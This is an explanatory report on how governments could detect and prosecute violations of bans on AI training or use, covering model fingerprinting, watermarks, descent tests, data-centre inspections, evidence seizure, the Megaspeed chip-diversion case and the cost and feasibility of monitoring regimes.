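A service open to the public is the easiest to detect because it has to attract users. An investigator can find it through advertisements or a search engine, open an account and keep a record of what it produces. The payment for the account leads to a bank or card company, and the service's internet address usually leads to a hosting company, though both companies may be abroad.

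*EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the European Commission questioned Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about "nudification" apps on the first day of the EU ban. These apps make people in photographs appear naked. The Commission asked how the companies had assessed the risks and what they were doing to stop users, including children, from downloading illegal apps. It sent these requests for information under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms. The requests do not establish that any company broke the law.

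The Romanian news article *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală* reports that the Commission started with app stores because they are often the main way people reach nudification apps. A few companies can therefore cut off many services without anyone inspecting a chip. But removing an app from a store does not delete the model, and the operator may still offer it through a website.

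National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. The regulation generally gives the AI Office sole responsibility for systems whose developer, or its corporate group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for systems built into very large platforms and search engines. The office can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines. If a national authority asks it to act, it has up to four months to say whether it will, and a small app could gain many users in that time.

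The authorities also rely on the public. People and organisations can complain or go directly to court, and the Commission has set up a complaint form for systems under the AI Office, as The Brussels Times reports. Complaints should work better for intimate images than for a general ban on AI models. A person who finds a fake picture of herself online knows something is wrong, but customers of an unlicensed chatbot may be happy with it and have no reason to ask which model it uses.

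### Identifying a model from its outputs

A service can offer a model under any name, so investigators need to check the name against the model's outputs. Language models usually choose each word at random from a list of likely ones, and different models give the same words different probabilities. Investigators may learn little from one answer, but many answers to the same questions form a recognisable pattern.

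Suppose an investigator asks for a random number between 1 and 10. The banned model answers 7 in 80 per cent of cases and a lawful model does so in 50 per cent. A suspected service answers 7 in 16 out of 20 attempts. The ratio of the two probabilities is:

(0.8 ÷ 0.5)¹⁶ × (0.2 ÷ 0.5)⁴ ≈ 47

The result is 47 times as likely if the service runs the banned model as if it runs the lawful one. Further questions would strengthen or weaken the case. But the calculation compares only these two models, and a third that the investigator hasn't considered might also answer "7" 80 per cent of the time.

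Researchers can identify the model behind a service with good accuracy when they know all the candidates. In 2024 Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese introduced LLMmap, a method that sends a few chosen questions to an unknown service and gives the answers to a classifier. With as few as eight questions, it distinguished 42 language model versions with more than 95 per cent accuracy. It also worked when the service added hidden instructions or changed how randomly the model chose its words. That accuracy would be acceptable for choosing which services to investigate, but the method would still mislabel up to one service in twenty.

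Ordinary text can also be enough to identify the model that wrote it. In a 2025 paper, *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to tell apart texts by ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It named the right model for 97.1 per cent of new texts, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. Much of the difference between the models' texts remained after another model rewrote, translated or summarised them. This is encouraging for investigators who have only published documents to work from, but telling five well-known models apart is easier than telling apart thousands of modified copies of the same open model.

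To prove that someone broke a ban on a particular set of weights, investigators have to distinguish those weights from closely related ones. In *Model Equality Testing*, published in 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin collected answers from a service and from a trusted copy of the model, then tested whether both sets could have come from the same source. With an average of ten answers per question, their test detected altered versions of the model 77.4 per cent of the time in the median case. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each serving one of four Llama models from Meta, and at 11 of them the answers differed significantly from those of the weights Meta had released.

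Those differences do not necessarily mean that the providers were dishonest. A provider may compress a model to save memory or use software that handles numbers differently. An enforcer could therefore miss a service running a compressed copy of a banned model, because the copy might not match the original. A match would not prove that two models are the same either, because the test is designed to detect differences and, in the median case, missed almost a quarter of altered versions.

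Developers can make identification more reliable by adding a watermark. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes one method. Before the model chooses each token, a program uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary into two lists and makes the model favour the first. A detector that can reproduce the lists counts how many tokens come from the first list. If the lists are equal in size, an ordinary text of 200 tokens would contain 100 of them on average. If a text has 140, the probability of a count that high by chance is about one in 100 million.

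This calculation gives prosecutors a much clearer error rate than a classifier does. However, the watermark comes from the program that runs the model and may not be built into the weights. A developer can enforce it on its own service but cannot be sure that people who download the weights will use it. A watermark is therefore much more useful for tracing outputs from an approved service than for finding unauthorised copies.

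### Use inside a company

A company that uses a banned model only for its own work does not have to advertise the model or show anyone the results. A pharmaceutical company, for example, might run the model to analyse experiments and publish only a list of promising molecules. An investigator could not tell from the list whether a model had helped to produce it, or which one.

If the company rents its chips, the cloud provider can confirm who used them and for how long, but usually not which model the company ran. If the company reaches the model through the developer's own service, the developer may have the prompts and answers. The regulation suggests that suppliers who keep effective control of a system, for instance through a web interface, may be able to track and report misuse, subject to privacy law. A developer that has published its weights has no such control over later users.

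The company's own logs would usually be the best record, since they could show which weights it loaded, who sent prompts and what those people asked for. Under a law like the EU's, the prompts would also be evidence of purpose. But the company may not have kept its logs, and a regulator needs a reason to demand them. An employee will often have to provide that reason, because staff who use the system every day may know its name and how the company obtained it.

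At a site already being monitored, inspectors can use recomputation to check whether the operator runs the model it has declared. An investigator who is only a customer lacks the operator's logs and has to rely on the statistical methods above.

Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, if a company commits the section 72 offence with the consent or connivance of a director or manager, that person also commits it. A similar rule in an AI ban would give senior staff a reason to ask where a model came from, and investigators a reason to look for emails showing what those staff knew.

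### Private computers

A model can run on a private computer without an internet connection, an account or an unusual electricity bill. The owner's internet provider may have seen a large download, but games and films also take up tens of gigabytes. A website that hosts weights may have logs showing which IP addresses downloaded a particular file, but these are a useful lead only if few people had a reason to want it.

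Investigators are therefore more likely to find a private user through someone else. If police arrest a person who sells adapted models, payment records and messages can lead them to the buyers. Users may also reveal themselves by sharing images or text, although they might have made these with a lawful model. If the owner of a powerful model uses it alone and tells nobody about it, investigators may have no lead.

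A possession offence helps once police have a suspect, because they need to find only the file, not evidence of a particular occasion when the suspect ran the model. The British approach works best for files adapted for an obviously criminal use. If it were applied to general-purpose models, many ordinary people who had downloaded the weights legally could become offenders when the law took effect. Lawmakers would need to give owners time to delete their copies, and would have to decide how to treat backups and lightly modified versions.

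British border officers already have a scanner that can check a phone or laptop for child abuse images in about 15 seconds. It compares the files on the device with the Child Abuse Image Database, which contains millions of files from police investigations. The factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* reports that about 20 per cent of people in trials refused when officers asked for consent. Of 44 devices that officers examined, 70 per cent provided useful intelligence. The factsheet doesn't explain how officers chose the travellers, so the 70 per cent figure doesn't show how common such material is.

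The act lets officers require a traveller to unlock a device if they reasonably suspect that it contains abuse material. Refusing without reasonable cause can lead to arrest, seizure of the device and a full forensic examination. The quick scan finds only known images, so it would not flag a device with an image generator on it unless the owner had also kept known images there, perhaps to train the generator. Officers could in principle scan for listed weights files as well, but matching by cryptographic hash would fail after any change to the file. Border scans would also miss anyone who downloaded the file at home instead of carrying it across a border.

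## Gathering evidence: inspections, seized machines and witnesses

A prosecutor who charges a company with illegal training has to reconstruct a computation that may have ended months earlier, and then connect it to particular people. Most of the evidence could have an innocent explanation, so prosecutors will usually need several pieces that support one another.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

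| What to prove | Useful evidence | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant was responsible | Accounts, door-access records, contracts, witnesses | Somebody else used the account or rented the chips |
| The chips trained a model | Checkpoints, job logs, code | The chips were running a finished model |
| The training exceeded the limit | Chip-hours, training logs, electricity records | There were several smaller, lawful runs |
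| No licence covered it | The regulator's own register | A related company held the licence |
| The defendant knew, if the law requires it | Messages, false declarations, attempts to hide the work | Somebody made an honest mistake in the estimate |

Suppose a job log shows that one account used 2,000 H100s continuously for 45 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, the chips would have performed 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations. The defence could argue that utilisation was lower, but even at 20 per cent, the bottom of the normal range, the total is 1.5 × 10²⁴, which still exceeds the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴. A careful prosecutor would therefore present the lower figure. The log does not show whether the chips trained one model or five, so the prosecutor would need checkpoints or a witness to settle that.

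A criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. A regulator usually needs less proof to impose a fine, and often does not have to prove intent. An international inspectorate has to convince other governments, some of which may have political reasons to reject its evidence.

### Powers to demand evidence

| Power | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 91 | Documents and information from providers of general-purpose models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
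| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Access to a model for evaluation | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Domestic search warrant | Premises, machines and files | Exists, but a ban would have to create the offence |
| Export-control check | Controlled goods after delivery, including abroad | Exists |
| Challenge inspection | A suspected site in another country | Exists for chemical weapons; a proposal for AI |

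Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand the technical documentation that the Act requires and any further information it needs to check compliance. It must state the purpose of the request and set a deadline. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, and can ask for access through an interface or to the source code. A provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's questions to app stores and other platforms in December 2026 relied on the Digital Services Act, not on Article 91.

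These powers work better on a known product than on a secret training run. The Commission has to know whom to ask, and most of the duties concern models that a company places on the EU market. An evaluation under Article 92 would not reveal the training compute.

Police with a search warrant can take evidence that a suspect would not hand over voluntarily. In the United States, a judge must first find probable cause, and the warrant must describe the place to search and the things to seize. An alarm from a power meter would be weak grounds by itself, because many such alarms are false. Missing chips, an unexplained electricity bill and an employee's statement would together make a much stronger application.

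American agents have also hidden location trackers in shipments of AI servers, according to anonymous sources who spoke to Reuters. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) argues that agents need either a warrant or the company's consent, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that tracking a suspect by GPS without a warrant was unconstitutional. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia* cites Reuters as reporting that export agents can sometimes use trackers with only administrative approval. A tracker shows where a crate went, which is enough to prove smuggling but not illegal training.

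Export officials can also visit the buyer. Wasil and colleagues describe the State Department's Blue Lantern programme, which checks buyers of American defence equipment before a licence is granted, before shipment and after delivery. These officials have no police powers abroad, so they depend on the cooperation of the host government and often of the buyer.

### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the best-known rules for inspecting a site at short notice. Any member can request an inspection of a suspected site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council vote against it within 12 hours. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country, and must let it into the site within 108 hours of its arrival. The state can protect secrets through "managed access", for example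 by covering equipment, logging off computers or limiting inspectors to a few rooms they choose at random.

This timetable would be far too slow for AI. Chemical residues are hard to remove completely, but five days are enough to erase every disk in a data centre. The convention lets inspectors watch the exits and check departing vehicles, but it exempts private cars and people on foot. A person could carry out the weights of a large model on a drive in a pocket. An AI treaty would need to give inspectors access within hours, require records to be preserved from the moment of the request, and allow searches of people who leave.

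Members also have to be willing to use the procedure. By 2025, 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force, no member had requested a challenge inspection. A government that requests one loses credibility if inspectors find nothing, and it may have to reveal how it learned of the site. An AI treaty could reduce this problem by letting the inspectorate start an inspection itself after specified events, such as chips failing to respond to location checks.

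Wasil and colleagues propose separate inspections of data centres and of the companies that develop models. At a data centre, inspectors would count chips and check the hardware, but they would probably need chips that log their activity to detect illegal training. At a developer's offices, they would interview staff, audit documents and training records, and possibly review code. Scher and Thiergart argue that such physical access can often substitute for technical tools that are not ready. Their argument is reasonable for a state willing to open its sites, but no AI treaty yet obliges any state to do so.

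### Securing a data centre

Inspectors who enter a data centre should leave the power on. AI chips lose their memory contents without power, and these may include the model, the latest training data and the keys to encrypted disks. Inspectors also have to cut the site's external connections, so that nobody can delete files remotely, while leaving the internal network running. They should keep staff away from the controls but nearby, because they may need help understanding how the cluster works.

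They then record what will disappear soonest. Guidelines for computer investigations put memory and running programs before disks, and disks before archived copies. In a data centre, inspectors would photograph the screens, save the list of running jobs and copy the memory of selected chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 1,000 of them hold 80 terabytes. A fast portable drive can write about one gigabyte a second, so copying that much to one drive would take 22 hours, and copying the memory of 100,000 chips would take three months. Inspectors could use many drives at once, but they don't need to copy everything. Large training runs usually keep several identical copies of the weights on different chips, and one complete copy is enough.

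The job scheduler's logs show which account started a job, how many chips it used and for how long. The training program usually records the model's error at intervals, and the code repository shows who changed the settings. Inspectors should copy all these records and compare them, because an operator who falsifies one may forget another. For example, a checkpoint saved on Thursday would contradict a scheduler log showing that the job ended on Tuesday. Tamper-evident logs made for verification would be stronger evidence, but inspectors can expect to find them only if the law required them before the run began.

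Encryption can stop inspectors from reading a seized disk. If the machine is running and the disk is already unlocked, they can copy the files in readable form. Once the machine is off, they need the key. British law lets the authorities order a person to disclose a key and punishes refusal with up to two years in prison, or five in cases involving national security or child indecency. In the United States, courts disagree about when the constitutional protection against self-incrimination allows a suspect to refuse. A treaty could treat refusal as a violation in itself, but inspectors would still not know what was on the disk. Chips with confidential computing pose a similar problem, because the protection that keeps lawful customers' data from the data centre's owner can also keep evidence from the police.

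At one gigabyte a second, inspectors could copy the finished weights of a model with a trillion parameters in about half an hour. A full training checkpoint, which also contains the running averages needed to continue training, takes up about 14 terabytes and would take almost four hours. If the operator has kept 100 such checkpoints, copying them all at that speed would take 16 days. Inspectors might therefore copy only the first, the last and a random selection, and seal the storage equipment that holds the rest. Seizing the original machines would be simpler, but at a cloud provider this could also shut down services that hospitals and shops use.

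Inspectors have to prove that nobody altered the evidence after the seizure. They compute a cryptographic hash of each file as they copy it and keep a record, called the chain of custody, of who holds the drive until the trial. An expert can later recompute the hash to show that the copy is identical. American federal courts accept a written certificate of this process, so the technician doesn't always have to testify. The hash can't show whether the operator altered the file before the seizure.

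### What a weights file can show

An examiner can learn a good deal about a model's design from the file that holds its weights. The file normally lists the name and dimensions of each block of numbers, which show how many layers the network has and how wide they are. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers of about 218 million weights each, plus two tables of about 525 million weights each that convert tokens to numbers and back. The total is 8.03 billion weights, or 16 gigabytes at two bytes each.

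The number of weights is only half of what the examiner needs to calculate the training compute, because the other half is the number of training tokens. A full checkpoint can help, since it often includes a count of the updates so far. Suppose a seized checkpoint of a model with 70 billion weights records 500,000 updates, and a settings file gives 16 million tokens per update. The model has then processed 8 trillion tokens:

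6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 8 × 10¹² = 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations

This calculation would be strong evidence of a run above the MIRI limit if job logs or electricity records matched it. But anyone can edit the counter, and a suspect could claim to have downloaded the checkpoint from someone else. Developers normally remove the counter and the running averages before distributing a finished model, so an examiner who has only those weights cannot do the calculation.

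It is also hard to prove when a model was trained. A file's creation date may only show when somebody copied it, and the owner can change it. The examiner can instead test the model on recent events. If the ban began in January and the model can name the winner of a June election without access to the internet, somebody must have trained it after the election. But this could have been a small amount of further training on an old model, so the test can prove that some training took place after the ban without showing that it exceeded the limit.

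Investigators cannot tell from a model's weights alone who trained it. A model trained on another company's outputs may generate text naming that company as its developer, and a copied file is identical to the original. To connect a file to a suspect, investigators need other evidence, such as login records, a payment for the chips or a colleague's testimony.

### Tests of descent from a known model

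Investigators can test whether a seized model descends from a model they already have. Further training usually changes each weight only slightly, so the two files remain similar even though their hashes differ.

In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu and colleagues turned this similarity into a statistical test. The units inside a layer of a network have no natural order, and a program can shuffle them, along with their connections, without changing what the model does. If two developers train models from separate random starting points, there is no reason for the seventh unit in one to resemble the seventh in the other. The test measures how similar the two models are, then repeatedly shuffles the units of one and measures again each time. If the original order gives a closer match than all of 999 shuffled versions, the probability of that happening with separately trained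 models is one in 1,000.

The researchers applied their tests to all 210 pairs among 21 public models and correctly identified every related pair. An owner could defeat the simplest version by shuffling the model's units before the police arrive. A second test first works out which units correspond, and it still worked after such changes and even after the researchers retrained individual layers. Unlike the simplest version, it doesn't provide an exact probability, although in the experiments it behaved as if it did.

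Investigators who can only put questions to a model have less reliable methods. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, also from 2025, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena tested whether one model was derived from another by checking whether their answers agreed unusually often. Across more than 600 models, 90 to 95 per cent of those the test named as descendants really were, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of all the descendants. The models had at most four billion parameters, so these rates may not apply to larger ones. Like the tests that identify a service from its outputs, this one could help investigators choose suspects, but its results would not be enough for a conviction.

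An examiner should demand much stronger evidence of a match when searching a large collection of models than when checking one named model. If the examiner compares a seized model with 1,000 unrelated models and accepts any similarity that would occur by chance only once in 1,000 comparisons, a false match is likely.

Proof that a seized model was derived from another can help the prosecution or the defence. If the suspect was forbidden to have the original model, the match is evidence of illegal copying. If the original is public, its developer may have done most of the training and the suspect only a little, so the case would depend on the limit for further training. The test can show that two models are related, but investigators need dated records to show which came first.

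If the suspect's model matches no known model, it is more likely that the suspect trained it from scratch, which would have taken far more computation than adapting an existing one. That inference depends on how complete the investigators' collection of models is, because the suspect could have adapted another company's unpublished model.

### Estimating training compute from performance

An examiner without training records might try to work backwards from how well the model performs. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted this formula to the results:

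loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The examiner can count *N*, measure the loss, and then solve for *D*.

For a model with 70 billion parameters, a loss of 1.937 implies about 1.4 trillion training tokens, or 5.9 × 10²³ operations. A loss of 1.887 implies about 5.2 trillion tokens, or 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The first result is below the MIRI limit and the second is more than twice that limit, yet the losses differ by less than 3 per cent. Cleaner training data or a better network design could easily produce that difference. The loss also depends on the test text and on how the program divides it into tokens. The formula itself is uncertain, since Epoch AI researchers who re-estimated it in 2024 obtained noticeably different constants.

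An examiner also has to guess when the training took place. Because algorithms keep improving, a two-year error in the date could change the estimate of training compute ninefold, and distillation would add to the uncertainty. Unexpectedly good performance is therefore a reason to demand the developer's records, but a court should not accept it as a measurement of that compute.

### Witnesses, messages and invoices

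An employee can tell investigators things that no file contains, such as who ordered the run and whether the managers knew it was illegal. A scheduler's log may show only that an account named "research-7" used 2,000 chips, but the engineer who used the account can say what the job was and who approved it. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking many claims, including those about how a company develops its models.

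Witnesses can also be mistaken, hold a grudge or want a reward, so investigators need to check their statements against records. Invoices are useful for this because the supplier has its own copy. Messages can show what someone knew more directly than testimony or invoices can. A manager who messages an engineer asking to split a job so that it won't appear in a report can hardly claim not to have known about the reporting rule.

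The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows how records can expose concealment. According to the indictment, he copied confidential information about Google's AI chips and data centres into a note-taking program, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Prosecutors also alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office while Ding was in China. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone had used the information to build a computer, which would have been much harder.

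The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, contractors and job applicants who had reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true. The authority that receives a report must normally acknowledge it within seven days and give a substantive response within three months, or six in justified cases. An employer that then dismisses or demotes the person must prove that it had another reason. The directive does not protect people who commit a separate crime, such as hacking, to obtain the information. The AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, nine months before this protection applied.

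Unlike the directive, American securities law requires the government to pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected, as Wasil and colleagues explain. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' funds at the bank Merrill Lynch helped produce a $415 million settlement in 2016 and qualified for $83 million between them. A large reward may persuade an engineer to risk a well-paid career, though it also gives the defence a reason to question the engineer's honesty.

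A secretive operator may stop staff from contacting the authorities. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors hold regular interviews in person, so that employees don't have to make the first approach. These interviews would work best if inspectors spoke to everyone in private, because the employer would know whom to blame if they called in only the people they suspected of talking.

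### The Megaspeed investigation

American officials suspect that Megaspeed, a company that rented out computing power, diverted restricted Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies this. The case concerns export controls, not illegal training, but it is useful because investigators in several countries have tried to find out what happened to AI chips after a lawful sale.

The US Commerce Department opened the case in 2024 after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department summarised in The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). In May 2025 it asked Nvidia about indirect as well as direct sales, which was important because a company can buy through distributors that its own records do not mention. By approaching the supplier before visiting the buyer, the agents could get independent figures to compare with what they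 found.

On 24 June 2025, American export officials checked Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang, its chief executive at the time. HeadTopics' *Singapore bars Alice Huang, linked to Nvidia CEO, since February* (2026) describes the check as voluntary. The departments' joint statement, issued in November 2026 after the inquiry had become criminal, announced no charges against Megaspeed and did not specify which chips or rules were at issue.

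Singapore had begun its own investigation in February 2025. According to The Business Times' *Singapore bars Alice Huang, woman tied to affair with Nvidia's Jensen Huang*, police raided 22 locations on 26 February after an anonymous tip-off, and prosecutors charged three men with fraud the next day over servers from Dell and Supermicro. The case involved transactions worth $390 million. Investigators also examined whether several other companies, including Megaspeed, had made false declarations.

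The companies had sent servers through Singapore to Malaysia. To prove that a declaration was false, the police had to show that the servers later went somewhere else, and the evidence for that was abroad. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026) reports that Singapore asked the United States and other countries for information. Singapore particularly wanted records from Supermicro, but said that the company had provided "limited cooperation" and that American authorities had given little help despite repeated requests. HeadTopics' *FBI investiga a Alice Huang y Megaspeed por contrabando de chips Nvidia* reports that a Supermicro spokesperson said Megaspeed was never a customer. Both statements could be true, since Singapore was investigating several companies.

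In February 2026, Singapore's police and prosecutors concluded that they had too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for supplying inaccurate information about her role, returned the passport they had taken in June 2025, and barred her from coming back. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continued, but none of the six had been in Singapore since it began, so investigators lacked most of the witnesses as well as the foreign records.

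The two governments also seem to have started without consulting each other. Singapore's home affairs ministry said it first learned of American interest in the company from the June 2025 check, four months into its own investigation. A treaty on AI development could require members to notify one another when they open a case, though a government may hesitate if it thinks officials in the other country are protecting the suspect.

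Indonesian police searched premises of Megaspeed's local subsidiary in early 2026 at the FBI's request. They found server racks that appeared never to have been unpacked, but no AI chips, according to an unnamed official quoted in The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). The official alleged that most of the company's Nvidia hardware had probably passed through Indonesia to China. NDTV's *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026) adds that Reuters had seen shipping records of the subsidiary importing Nvidia hardware, including H100s, between 2024 and 2026.

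Import records and empty racks together are a good reason to ask where the chips are, but they don't prove that anyone sent the chips to China. The subsidiary used space at more than one address, so the chips could have been elsewhere in Indonesia. The account of the search also comes from one anonymous source. Megaspeed says it has hired an American law firm to lead a count of its chips. Investigators could start from that count, but they would have to check the chips themselves because Megaspeed, the suspect, is paying for the count.

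In November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, which requires suppliers to obtain a licence before selling them American goods covered by export rules. Officials will normally refuse these licences. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the department's reason, a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. The department did not have to prove that any diversion had happened. An enforcer of an AI ban could use a similar power to cut off a suspect's supply of chips during a criminal investigation. It would need a quick appeal procedure, since the suspect might be innocent.

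By early December 2026, about two years into the investigation, American prosecutors were stepping up efforts to charge people associated with Megaspeed.

### What has worked in smuggling cases

The joint statement said that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six other investigations into semiconductor smuggling. Courts have not tested most of these accusations, but Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Justice Department said they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips.

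| Case | Stage | Main evidence described |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | Guilty pleas, October 2025 | False shipping papers and more than $50 million in payments traced to China |
| Supermicro's co-founder and two others, New York | Charged | Allegedly forged documents and sales through an outside company |
| Li Ming, Singapore | Charged, on bail | Allegedly false statements to a supplier about who would use the servers |

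Hsu pleaded guilty, so no jury had to weigh the evidence, and more than the shipping papers and payments may have persuaded him to plead. But the two fit together well, because the papers hid what the goods were and where they were going, and the payments pointed to the real customers. A false description also suggests that the exporter knew the shipment was illegal, which is often the hardest thing to prove.

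Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, so its prosecutors accuse Li of deceiving the supplier. They allege that he said the servers were for his own company in Singapore, but that they went to Malaysia and then to an unidentified third place, according to ETV Bharat's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026). The Wall Street Journal's sources link him to Megaspeed, but the charges do not name the company. To convict him of fraud, prosecutors would have to prove that he lied about where the servers were going, but might not have to show who finally received them.

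Messages between suspects can also show what they knew. In another American case, a suspect told others to "pay attention to see if there is a tracker on it", according to court documents reported by Tom's Hardware. Someone who believed the shipment was lawful would have had little reason to worry about a government tracker.

These prosecutors had to prove what the goods were, where they were going and that the defendants knew about the restriction, but not what the chips computed. A ban on AI development could copy this approach by making it an offence to file a false declaration, hide a cluster or destroy training records. Prosecutors could then win a conviction against a company that declared 1,000 chips and had 5,000, even if its engineers had erased the model. The penalties would have to be severe enough that a developer couldn't benefit from committing these offences to hide an illegal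 training run.

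## Judging whether a monitoring regime is feasible

Whether a monitoring regime can find dangerous violators in time to stop them depends on the limit the ban sets, how many chips inspectors cannot account for, and whether the country under inspection wants the ban.

### Six tests

| Test | What a government should establish | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest violation that matters | How large a training run would be dangerous | Proposed limits differ by a factor of a million |
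| Time to detect | Whether inspectors would find the run before it ended | Nobody has tried this on a hidden cluster |
| False accusations | How often honest operators would come under suspicion | Error rates for one or a few chips, not whole sites |
| Cost | The price of inspectors, equipment and lost business | About 1,700 inspectors to check chips at a limit of 10²⁴ operations |
| Exposure of secrets | What inspectors would learn about models and customers | Much depends on trusted equipment that engineers are still developing |
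| Response after detection | Who could stop the run, and how quickly | The Megaspeed case produced no charges in two years |

Detection and response have to fit into the time the violator needs:

time to detect + time to confirm + time to respond < time to finish the run

Suppose a secret run takes 73 days. If inspectors notice missing chips after 40 days, need 10 more to get into the site, and the government takes another 14 to cut the power, the run stops nine days before it would have finished. A one-week run would finish long before inspectors noticed the missing chips. The forum post *AI breakout time* suggests setting the ban's threshold according to how long a skilled team would need to break out.

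### A worked example: 2 per cent of the chips are missing

Suppose a country has 2 million H100-equivalents, about as many as Epoch AI's estimates imply for China at the end of 2025, and inspectors can account for 98 per cent of them. The other 2 per cent is 40,000 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation they could perform:

40,000 × 3.4 × 10¹⁹ = 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations a day

They would therefore reach 10²⁶ operations in about 73 days. They would need about a year to match a five-month run on 100,000 chips, which is roughly Fithian's estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

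| Size of run in FLOP | Time for 40,000 chips | Chance of discovery before the run ends | Hidden chips that would need a full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 18 hours | Under 1% | 80 (0.004% of the total) |
| 10²⁵ | 7 days | 5% | 800 (0.04%) |
| 10²⁶ | 73 days | 43% | 8,000 (0.4%) |
| 5.1 × 10²⁶ (100,000 chips for five months) | 375 days | 94% | 41,000 (2%) |

The third column assumes, for illustration, that inspectors have an even chance of finding the cluster in any three months. Under this assumption, the verdict depends heavily on the threshold. With the same chips unaccounted for, the same inspectors would probably catch an attempt to match Astra but almost certainly miss a training run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴.

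The 40,000 missing chips might not all be in one place. If they were, the site would draw 70 to 80 megawatts, enough to give a satellite search some chance of finding it. Some of the chips might also be broken, scrapped or listed twice. If honest owners' records are typically wrong by 1 per cent, an innocent country with 2 million chips would have 20,000 unaccounted for. Inspectors would need to learn the normal error rate from countries they trust before treating a gap as evidence of cheating.

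However, 2 per cent may be too optimistic for a first count. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took 660,000 chips into China. If inspectors missed all of them, those chips could complete an Astra-sized run in 23 days.

The problem gets worse each year as training needs less computation. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, 40,000 chips could match the result of today's 375-day run in 42 days after two years and 14 days after three. After ten years, 16 H100s could do it in about 16 days, and the MIRI draft would not require anyone to register that few. A ten-year extrapolation is unreliable, and a ban would probably slow progress by leaving researchers fewer chips for experiments. But even if the requirement halved only every two years, the 40,000 chips would need just 12 days after ten years. To keep the run at about a year, inspectors would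 have to reduce the number of missing chips from 41,000 to about 1,300. Many hidden chips would wear out in ten years, which would help if nobody could replace them.

### Staff and money

In the mid-2020s, the International Atomic Energy Agency had a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year and spent somewhat more than a third of it on verification. That is roughly half a million euros for each of its 280 inspectors, including laboratories, equipment and analysts. At the same rate, 1,700 chip inspectors would cost about €900 million a year. The world's 22 million H100-equivalents would cost $660 billion at $30,000 each, so a year of inspections would cost less than 0.2 per cent of the price of the hardware.

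Governments could fund a monitoring regime more easily than they could staff it. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reported in August 2026 that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical AI verification. It wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year, and had earlier recommended a staff of 184. The institute considers this a minimum for advising the government and preparing for faster AI progress, but a treaty inspectorate would need far more people.

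The cost to industry is harder to estimate. On 14 September 2026, after several AI executives had called for a slowdown, Nvidia's shares fell 3 per cent, Intel's 6 per cent and those of SoftBank, an investor in OpenAI, 11 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). One day of trading is weak evidence of the long-term cost. An analyst told the newspaper that a pause in training would not slow AI companies' growth much, because they could keep selling access to their current models. Chipmakers would lose more under a plan that also stopped production of their main products.

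### Bans at home, between rivals and by force

A government can enforce a ban most easily inside its own borders, where it has police, courts and access to company records. The Institute for Progress thinks domestic enforcement may be feasible today without new technology, because companies would fear legal action. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a simple first step in *How to pace the US frontier*. Companies would have to use all their computing power for customer inference until the government had better rules ready. Inspectors could then treat any training as a violation without counting operations, although they might still mistake reinforcement learning for inference.

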